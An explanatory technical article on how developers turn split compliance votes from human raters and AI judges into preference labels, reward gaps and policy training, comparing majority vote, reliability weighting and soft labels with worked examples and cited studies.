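# Turning conflicting compliance labels into preference data and rewards

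## Compliance judgments, preference data and how often raters conflict

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly write a specification of how a model should behave and train the model to follow it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. A specification consists of provisions, which are single rules or clauses, such as a rule to respect people's privacy or to avoid regulated advice. It shapes the model largely through labels, which are raters' judgments of whether a response complies. Raters may be people or other AI models, and a training algorithm uses their labels to adjust the model.

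Raters often disagree, even when judging the same response against the same provision. The developer must then decide whether to keep the majority label, record how the votes split, give the item less weight, or drop it from the training data. Each option teaches the model something different about borderline requests.

### One item from specification to policy

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take a common painkiller with a prescribed drug. Response A answers the question in full. Response B declines and refers the user to a doctor. Five raters read the specification and judge which response complies better; three choose A and two choose B. The vote share for A, written p, is 0.6. A request that divides raters in this way is a borderline request, and the pair of responses with its conflicting labels is a contested item. Because the panel is small, its majority can differ from the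 majority of all possible raters. If 60% of all possible raters favored B, a random panel of five would still favor A about 32% of the time.

A rater may pass or fail each response separately. If response A passes and response B fails, the developer can record A as the winner. This gives a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. If both pass, there is no winner to record. Rankings provide more information. In a study described on OpenAI's alignment blog, about 1,000 participants from 19 countries each ranked four responses to a prompt, and each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons.

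In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge supplies the labels. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two phases. In the first, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using randomly drawn principles, and the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In the second, the new model writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle, and the developer uses these picks for reinforcement learning. One judge labels each pair under one principle, so the data show no conflict even where a second judge might have reversed the label.

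The usual next step is a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Developers mostly train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The probability depends only on their difference, the reward gap, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.41 gives 0.6 (the vote share in the medical example), and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

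Training adjusts the reward model to lower its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeled winner. With a gap of 2 in favor of A, the loss is 0.13 if the label names A and 2.13 if it names B, so a confident prediction produces a large loss when it contradicts the label. The raters' votes affect the loss only through the label. If the developer records only "A wins", a three-to-two vote produces the same loss as a unanimous one.

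Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to change the policy, the language model that talks to users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to produce text that scores well because of flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus beta times this divergence, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point for the same gain in reward. The size of the reward gap between A and B therefore matters as well as its sign, because a larger gap can outweigh the penalty for a larger change in the policy.

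Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measures how much the policy has raised the log-probabilities of A and B relative to the starting model, then subtracts B's increase from A's. Beta times this difference replaces the reward gap in the same Bradley-Terry loss.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The last assumption looks doubtful given how often raters disagree and why.

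### How often raters conflict

Many preference datasets don't show how often raters conflict. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public ones either rely on a single annotator per item or publish only one consensus label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual votes behind two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four raters compared each pair and marked their preference as significant or slight, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to preferences by treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

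They counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The medical example would qualify only if at least one of its five raters had more than a slight preference, so the figures leave out many mild splits. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences for opposite responses. Cohen's kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 when weighted to count large disagreements more heavily.

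Zhang, Wang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Heading | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
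| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply versus refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these conflicts concern taste. The medical example is a conflict over whether to comply or refuse, a category that accounts for only about one in twenty diverging pairs but is much more common among the most divisive prompts. The same researchers used a trained model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, by how much raters would probably disagree. Of the top 50, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing.

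Neither dataset asked raters to apply a specification. Most experiments on contested labels did not either. They use general preference or toxicity ratings, so applying their results to specification compliance is an inference.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on compliance in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated several hundred thousand user requests that each force a trade-off between two legitimate values, and collected answers from OpenAI's models. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full OpenAI Model Spec, a request and a response, and judged the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

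Any two of the judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. The overall Fleiss' kappa, an agreement score for more than two raters, was 0.42. Judges who flagged responses at random, but at the same rates as the panel, would agree on about 52% of pairwise comparisons. The actual average was 72%, a little over two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The pairwise figures also imply that the three judges split over whether to pass or flag about 42% of responses. The requests were difficult by design, so ordinary traffic would presumably produce fewer splits.

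One disputed case resembles the medical example. A user asked for a step-by-step breakdown of "your bank's" algorithm for deciding on loans. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's proprietary system and offered a simplified, educational version instead. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the response compliant because it revealed nothing confidential and served a legitimate purpose. But o3 classified the same content as financial advice, which broke the provision on regulated advice because it included neither a disclaimer nor a suggestion to consult a professional. The dispute is over whether an explanation labeled as educational still counts as advice, and careful readers could disagree about that.

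Neither judge was consistently stricter than the other. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 passed the resulting outline on the grounds that nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out established science sacrifices factual accuracy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text, and fewer to oversight or error.

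How often raters conflict also depends heavily on the provision. He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into separate rules and had five open models judge ordinary chatbot conversations against each rule. For 20 of the 56, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. A rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" split the panel in more than 85% of conversations, perhaps because most of them had little to do with humanity's benefit.

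Raters agree more often when they have detailed definitions of narrower categories, at least for some categories. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave people and AI models the same long definitions of harmful content; the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. When judging whether the user intended harm, three human raters disagreed on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech and 30.1% for non-violent crime, a far broader category. Three AI models disagreed on 1.4% and 8.4%, respectively. Berlin and Swanda both work on AI security at Cisco, and their task was content moderation, which is more clear-cut than judging whether a model handled a difficult request well.

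*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a smaller comparison that is closer to that second task. One human rater and one AI judge sorted responses into compliance, refusal, clarification and "safe help", which covers responses that limit inappropriate assistance and offer an alternative. They agreed on 68.6% of the responses. In 22 of the 33 disagreements, the human had chosen safe help; the judge called 15 of these compliance and six refusal. Response B in the medical example, which declines but points to a doctor, could similarly be labeled either refusal or safe help.

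### Three sources of a split vote

A three-to-two vote can result from rater error, an ambiguous provision or a real difference in values, and majority voting treats all three alike. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, calling the causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They argue that each calls for a different response: better training and quality control for error, clearer wording for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose perspectives to include where values differ.

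Their human evidence comes from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's response in each of 350 conversations. The researchers fitted a short list of if-then rules to each rater's labels, which predicts them from features of the conversation such as "the model changes the subject". They fitted another list to safety experts' labels and compared the two. Rules found only on a rater's list indicate where and on what grounds the rater disagrees with the experts.

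Some of these rules exposed plain mistakes, such as raters marking a response unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task concerned only the model's response. Berlin and Swanda saw a similar failure, in which raters put a conversation in one category and didn't check whether a second also applied. Ghafouri and colleagues add a subtler problem, which is that people with no real opinion still give a label because the form requires one. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more votes helps with random errors, but not when most of the panel has misread the instructions in the same way.

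Other splits in DICES traced back to the guidelines. When a user said something offensive and the model changed the subject, the experts considered the response safe, while some raters felt that silence amounted to acceptance. The guidelines did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. Rewording can greatly reduce disagreement of this kind. In a study by He and colleagues, one AI judge applied each of five contentious rules under twelve reading strategies borrowed from legal interpretation, and the researchers searched for new wordings that reduced disagreement between the strategies. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty. When it was revised to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them, average disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. A plausible reason is that a response such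 as a cake recipe neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so it could violate the original rule but not the revised one.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguous instructions from impossibility, its term for items whose data do not contain enough information to settle the label. If the user in the medical example never names the prescribed drug, raters may be guessing at different drugs, and rewriting the provision will not resolve their disagreement.

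Differences in values are harder to isolate. In one DICES conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated raters judged this unsafe, while most raters with a high school education or less judged it safe. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that education causes such views, and they warn against predicting individual judgments from group patterns. Raters might divide similarly over response A. A developer may settle such differences by changing the specification. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people whose views largely matched the Model Spec. The company then adopted some changes where they did not.

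Ambiguity is hard to separate from values, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, because clarifying a vague provision usually means choosing between values. The torture rule, for example, went from a duty to oppose something to a ban on endorsing it. That is arguably a different rule, though most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how far diverse stakeholders would disagree about whether concrete actions comply with it. The measure is practical, but a high score could come from loose wording or from stakeholders filling a gap with their own values.

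Some checks help tell the sources of disagreement apart. A rater who reverses a verdict on seeing the same item again probably had no firm view. Repeating items will not reveal that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" while others take it to mean "informative", so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing groups of raters or asking raters how they understood the criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that individual AI judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but differed substantially from one another, so running one judge five times is a poor substitute for using five judges.

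Agreement among AI judges can mislead as well. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three Thai bar examiners with 26 AI judges on the same 15 exam answers. Where the grading rules were silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings. The AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading, and none of the 26 reproduced the dissenting examiner's. A developer who used only AI judges would have had little reason to suspect a gap in the rules.

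In the medical example, how to interpret the recorded 0.6 depends on why the raters disagreed. If the two raters who chose B misread the task, the correct label is A and the vote share understates the case for it. If the provision is unclear about whether a full answer needs a referral to a doctor, the 0.6 applies only to the current wording, and a clearer text could move the vote in either direction. If all five raters understood the provision but differ about how much medical risk a user may choose to take, 0.6 is a rough estimate of how people divide on that question, and recording only that A won discards that estimate.

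## Majority vote and reliability-weighted vote

The simplest way to turn five conflicting votes into training data is to record the label with the most votes. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues treat data labeling as a voting problem and describe a single hard label per item, usually the majority's choice, as the more common approach. A three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one, and the two items can't be distinguished in later steps unless the developer also stores the votes.

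### How a hard label affects the reward gap

If g is the reward gap in favor of the labeled winner, the log loss is ln(1 + e^−g), which is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so one pair taken alone has no best gap. A gap of 0.41 would match the 60% vote share, but the loss there is 0.51, and any larger gap lowers it. DPO uses the same loss, so it also favors ever larger differences between the policy's log-probabilities.

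In practice the gap stays finite because training ends after a limited number of steps and a reward model gives similar pairs similar scores. Suppose the dataset contains many near-copies of the medical pair, each judged by a different panel of five, and 60% of all possible raters favor A. The majority label is then A on about 68% of the copies, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.77 instead of the 0.41 that matches the 60% share. If the developer keeps only the winner, collecting more votes per pair moves the gap further from the vote share. With 101 raters per pair, the majority favors A about 98% of the time and the best gap is nearly 4.

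### When the majority is probably right

That would be no loss if A were the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the strongest argument for voting. If a right answer exists and each rater independently finds it with a probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. With five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time.

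The margin also matters, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If each rater is right with probability r, and neither response is more likely to be right before the vote, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^d). For five raters with r = 0.7, this gives:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
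|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A three-to-two majority is thus no more trustworthy than a single rater, although it is the most common result. Good raters also often split. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. A split vote alone doesn't show that a provision is unclear or that values differ.

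The theorem covers only questions with a right answer. Sasahara and colleagues say that whether two drugs interact is such a question, but whether a policy is fair typically is not. The medical example may involve both kinds of question, since raters could disagree about whether the drugs interact or about how much risk a user may choose to take.

Compliance with a written rule looks more like a factual question than general preference does. A 2022 DeepMind project asked raters whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) takes this wording to suggest that the raters were detecting something objective. But the judges of the loan explanation were applying just such a rule, and they disagreed about what counts as advice.

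### Correlated errors

Even where a right answer exists, the jury calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number with independent errors is less than one.

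Kohli summarizes the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and five would be equivalent to just under 2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. Human raters did better, with every ten votes equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones, though that estimate treats the raters as interchangeable.

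AI judges' errors are also correlated on preference pairs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that ten AI judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91–93% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, the three models' individual accuracy averaged 71%, while their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs.

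Adding weaker judges can help because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-model judges to six frontier judges, the panel's effective number of independent votes on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models alone still did better, at 93.3%, so more independent information does not guarantee a more accurate majority vote. The researchers recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples. When they applied such a selector to eight factuality datasets, it chose plain majority vote every time.

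### Majorities on questions of value

If raters disagree because their values differ, there may be no error for a vote to correct. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that majority voting then removes minority perspectives from the data. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which raters from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and labeled posts differently from graduate students. Such raters are scarce on crowd-work platforms, so they would lose most votes there. Majority labels can also be inconsistent, because two panels may reach opposite verdicts on nearly identical posts. This adds noise to the reward model's training data, even if every rater was consistent.

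A developer can still reasonably defend majority vote as a fair way to settle a single question that has no right answer, but a preference dataset contains thousands of questions. If the same 40% of people favor a referral on every medical request, a large panel will outvote them nearly every time. Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportionality, the standard that a group's influence over a series of decisions should match its share of the people affected. Majority vote on each item can fail that standard badly. Defending majority vote as fair also requires raters who represent the people affected, and a panel of AI judges may not.

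### Ties and even-sized panels

An even-sized panel can tie. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges tied on 13% of RewardBench pairs, and a panel of six tied on about 19%. An odd number of raters prevents ties between two options if every rater picks one. With three possible labels, such as compliant, non-compliant and ambiguous, an odd panel can still tie.

Breaking ties with a coin flip treats both responses equally, but it gains no accuracy from the extra rater in an even-sized panel. Under the jury assumptions, four raters are exactly as accurate as three (78% when each is right 70% of the time), and six are as accurate as five. The coin flip also creates a hard label when the votes favor neither response, and the loss then widens the gap between the two responses in a random direction.

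A fixed rule for breaking ties can do more harm. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favor the response presented first, so breaking ties in its favor would add to that bias. Favoring the more cautious response would push the policy toward caution on the requests that divide raters most evenly. That may be the right choice, but the developer should state it in the specification. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to add another rater.

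### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A reliability-weighted vote gives more weight to raters who are more often right. If errors are independent, a vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds for their choice by nine (0.9/0.1), while a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. In the medical example, if the three raters who chose A are right 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 90% of the time, the weighted vote picks B over the majority's choice, with a 96% probability that B is right.

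Developers rarely know these accuracies. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates them from the votes. As *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains, it infers the true labels and the raters' reliabilities together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the formulas, which amount to four steps:

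1. Start with provisional labels, for example the majority's.
2. For each rater, estimate a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is true.
3. For each item, multiply the overall frequency of each possible true label by the probability that the raters would have voted as they did if it were true. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Re-estimate the frequencies and confusion matrices from these probabilities, and repeat from step 3 until the numbers settle.

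Steps 3 and 4 form an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden facts and updating the model that explains them. The confusion matrix is useful for pass-or-fail compliance labels because a rater's passes and fails can differ in reliability. If a strict rater fails many compliant responses but almost never passes a noncompliant one, a pass from that rater is strong evidence of compliance, while a fail is weak evidence of noncompliance.

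Step 3 multiplies the judges' probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent. If most judges make the same mistake, the algorithm can treat it as the correct answer and lower its reliability estimate for the judge who avoided it. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below plain majority vote, and its best result on any of four datasets closed only about a tenth of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. Trusted labels can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for a panel of two AI classifiers, which have no majority when they disagree.

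The original method also has a second weakness: it ignores how hard each item is. GLAD, an extension that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* also describes, gives each rater an ability and each item an ease, and bases the chance of a correct label on their product. On a very hard item even a capable rater is close to guessing, so a dissenting vote is weak evidence about the rater's reliability. Both methods still assume that every item has one true label.

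Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea during policy training in *RE-PO*. Their method handles each vote as a separate training example. It gives every rater a reliability η, which starts at 0.9 in the main experiments. For each vote it then computes the probability w that the label is correct:

w = qη / (qη + (1 − q)(1 − η))

Here q is the probability that the labeled winner is preferred, computed from the current policy with DPO's formula. If η is 0.9, w is 0.9 when the policy favors neither response (q = 0.5) and 0.16 when it strongly favors the labeled loser (q = 0.02). The method updates the policy with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one, then moves each rater's η a tenth of the way toward the average w of that rater's votes in the batch.

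Cao and colleagues write that a low w flips the direction of training toward the true preference, but their equations imply this only for raters whose η is below 0.5. When η is above 0.5, w is always larger than q, so the update still favors the recorded label, but more weakly. At q = 0.02, the update's strength drops from 0.98 in ordinary DPO to about 0.14.

With MultiPref's training data, which come from 227 identified raters, RE-PO scored higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. That score rose from 36.7 with DPO to 41.1 with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different AI judge.

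These results show that RE-PO improved on ordinary DPO, but Cao and colleagues report no comparison with majority-vote labels. The size of the gain may also depend on tuning. On another dataset, which did not identify its raters, RE-PO gained 7.0 points with a starting reliability of 0.9 but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with the three other values they tried. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality rather than compliance with a specification.

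### Whether frequent dissent means unreliability

RE-PO assumes that each pair has one noise-free preference, the label that raters would give if they made no errors. Under this assumption, a rater who often departs from that preference is unreliable. Some labels that RE-PO discounted do look like plain errors. In one case, the prompt called for only a category number, but the response labeled as better gave the right number followed by a long run of unrelated text. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

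But raters in MultiPref also dissent for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that they often disagreed over how a response should be organized or over refusals based on safety concerns. Identifying the cause of a disagreement also takes judgment. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same 50 pairs, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59). Still, a rater who consistently prefers short or cautious answers would often dissent without making a mistake.

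RE-PO measures such a rater against a policy that learns mostly from everyone else. Cao and colleagues found that most of the 227 raters had estimated reliabilities close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. They describe the raters in the tail as noisy, but the data can't rule out that some of them simply held a minority view. The method also closely recovered the reliability of simulated raters whose labels had added noise. This shows it can detect noise, but a rater with a coherent minority view would be a harder test. The proof that RE-PO recovers true reliability assumes a policy that already matches the true preferences.

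Reliability weighting can make a contested item look almost settled. Suppose the two raters who chose B in the medical example often dissent because they want a referral whenever a drug is involved. If a Dawid-Skene-style estimate puts their reliability at 0.6 and the other three raters' at 0.9, the three-to-two split gives a 99.7% probability that A is right. Because each rater has one reliability for all topics, the two dissenters' votes on privacy or copyright would also lose weight.

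A developer can check for this before applying the weights. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation between raters from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Dissent scattered across unrelated provisions suggests carelessness, but repeated dissent on one provision suggests that the rater interprets it differently or has a different view of the risk. It is safer to measure reliability on trusted items with undisputed answers, because raters then lose no weight for holding a minority view on contested items.

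## Soft labels that record the share of votes

A soft label records the share of votes each response received, which majority voting discards. In the medical example, the developer records 0.6 for response A and 0.4 for response B instead of "A wins". This changes only the target in the loss, not the raters, the reward model or the training algorithm.

### The loss and its minimum

If g is the reward gap r_A − r_B, the soft-label loss adds up the log loss for each possible winner, weighted by that response's share of the votes:

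L(g) = −p ln sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − sigmoid(g))

When p is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary hard-label loss. Its slope is simple:

dL/dg = sigmoid(g) − p

The slope is negative when the predicted probability is below p and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum, at sigmoid(g) = p. The gap at that minimum is g = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in the medical example. When the gap is 2, the model predicts 0.88. The slope there is −0.12 with a hard label for A, so training widens the gap further, but +0.28 with the soft label, so training narrows it.

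The loss on a split item never reaches zero. As Singh, Tiwari and colleagues explain in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), the loss equals the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they split, plus the KL divergence between the votes and the model's prediction. Training can reduce only the divergence. A three-to-two vote has an entropy of 0.673, so a dataset with many contested items will show a high loss even if the reward model fits it perfectly.

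Soft labels also remove the distortion that majority labels cause across similar items. On the near-copies of the medical pair, majority labels gave a best gap of 0.77. The vote shares there average 0.6, so soft labels give a best gap of 0.405 for any panel size.

### Training on every rater's vote

A developer can get the same result without soft labels by entering each vote as a separate hard-labeled example. In the medical case, A is the winner in three of the examples, each with a slope of sigmoid(g) − 1, and B is the winner in two, each with a slope of sigmoid(g). The slopes add up to 5 × sigmoid(g) − 3, or 5 × (sigmoid(g) − 0.6), which is the soft-label slope multiplied by the number of raters.

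If every item has the same number of raters, the multiplier is a constant, and dividing the loss by it makes the two methods identical. If panels differ in size, an item with ten votes counts twice as much as one with five. A developer who sends disputed items to extra raters can therefore accidentally give those items more influence over the reward model. Dividing each vote's loss by the size of its panel prevents this.

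Training can use fewer resources by drawing one vote per item at random in each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this gives the soft-label gradient on average, plus random variation that is largest on evenly split items. They tested it on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by many people. The log loss against the human votes was 0.505 with a fresh vote in each pass and 0.510 with soft labels, a difference well within chance. Majority labels gave 0.728. When they redrew the votes only every 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669. Reward models often train for a single pass, in which case each pair would contribute only one of its votes. Entering all the votes or using the soft label avoids discarding the others.

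### Small panels and label smoothing

Three raters can produce only four vote shares: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Shares of 1/3 and 2/3 correspond to reward gaps of −0.69 and 0.69, while 0 and 1 correspond to infinite gaps, as with hard labels. Small panels are often unanimous by chance. If 60% of all possible raters favor A, 28% of three-person panels and 9% of five-person panels will still be unanimous, some of them for B. Soft labels therefore limit the reward gap only on items where the panel happened to include a dissenter.

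A common correction adds one imaginary vote, or pseudo-vote, to each side before computing the share. If k of n raters choose A, the target becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it gives the expected share among all possible raters if every share was equally likely before the vote. Uniform label smoothing instead keeps only the winner and moves a fixed fraction of the target, here 0.1, to the loser.

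| Vote | Raw share | Best gap | Share with pseudo-votes | Best gap | Smoothed majority label | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Pseudo-votes keep the order of the items and matter less as panels grow, so a 50–0 vote gets a gap of 3.93. But they also pull every share toward one half. On the near-copies of the medical pair, the average target falls from 0.6 to 0.57, although the raw shares were right on average. The correction therefore helps most where the reward model can memorize individual pairs. It may also be too strong for a specification whose provisions are mostly clear, since most items should then have near-unanimous targets. Using half a pseudo-vote per side weakens the correction and raises the gap for a 5–0 vote to 2.40.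 A developer can choose the amount by having a large panel judge a sample of items and checking which correction best predicts the panel's vote shares from five votes.

Label smoothing limits the gap, but it gives the 3–2 item the same target as the 5–0 item. The resulting gap for the 3–2 item is more than five times as large as the raw vote share implies. On CIFAR-10H, smoothing reduced the log loss to 0.626, but this reduction from the majority-label loss was less than half of what soft labels achieved. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also measured how closely each model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement from image to image. The correlation was 0.39 with soft labels, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.21 with smoothing.

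The same researchers simulated small panels by sampling 5 to 50 votes per image. Presenting the sampled votes one at a time beat soft labels at every panel size. With five votes, drawing one at random in each pass gave a loss of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. The advantage was larger where the sampled votes differed more from the full set, which suggests that the added randomness kept the model from fitting vote shares that arose by chance. However, with only five training runs per setting, no single comparison was significant after correction for multiple tests.

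### Graded feedback as a source of soft labels

A developer who can't afford more raters can ask each one for a confidence rating and a second choice as well as a label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, used these answers from one to three raters to build soft labels for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. A classifier trained on the soft labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 74.5. Hard labels weighted by the same confidence ratings gave 73.1, and smoothing those labels uniformly gave 68.8. Confident raters agreed on the test tweets, so the result doesn't show how the method performs on contested items.

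Graded feedback on preference pairs usually uses a scale with options such as "better" and "slightly better". Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 could choose among four strengths of preference, but its developers merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences. Liu and colleagues instead convert each grade to a number and use that number in place of p in the soft-label loss. On a five-point scale, the numbers might be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

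Their method assumes that, for every pair, the average grade equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. To make it more plausible, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

Under this assumption, all scales lead to the same reward model if data are unlimited, so finer scales help only when data are limited. Liu and colleagues prove that a finer scale never increases Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee on how well a trained model will do on new data. The exact population share is best by this measure, a two-way choice is worst, and any other scale that meets the assumption falls between them.

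Their experiments used simulated raters. A large reward model's scores stood in for the population's preferences on a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, and the researchers generated labels from them on different scales. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
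|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the total gain was about half a percentage point. The simulation also guaranteed that the labels met the crowd assumption, which real raters may not meet.

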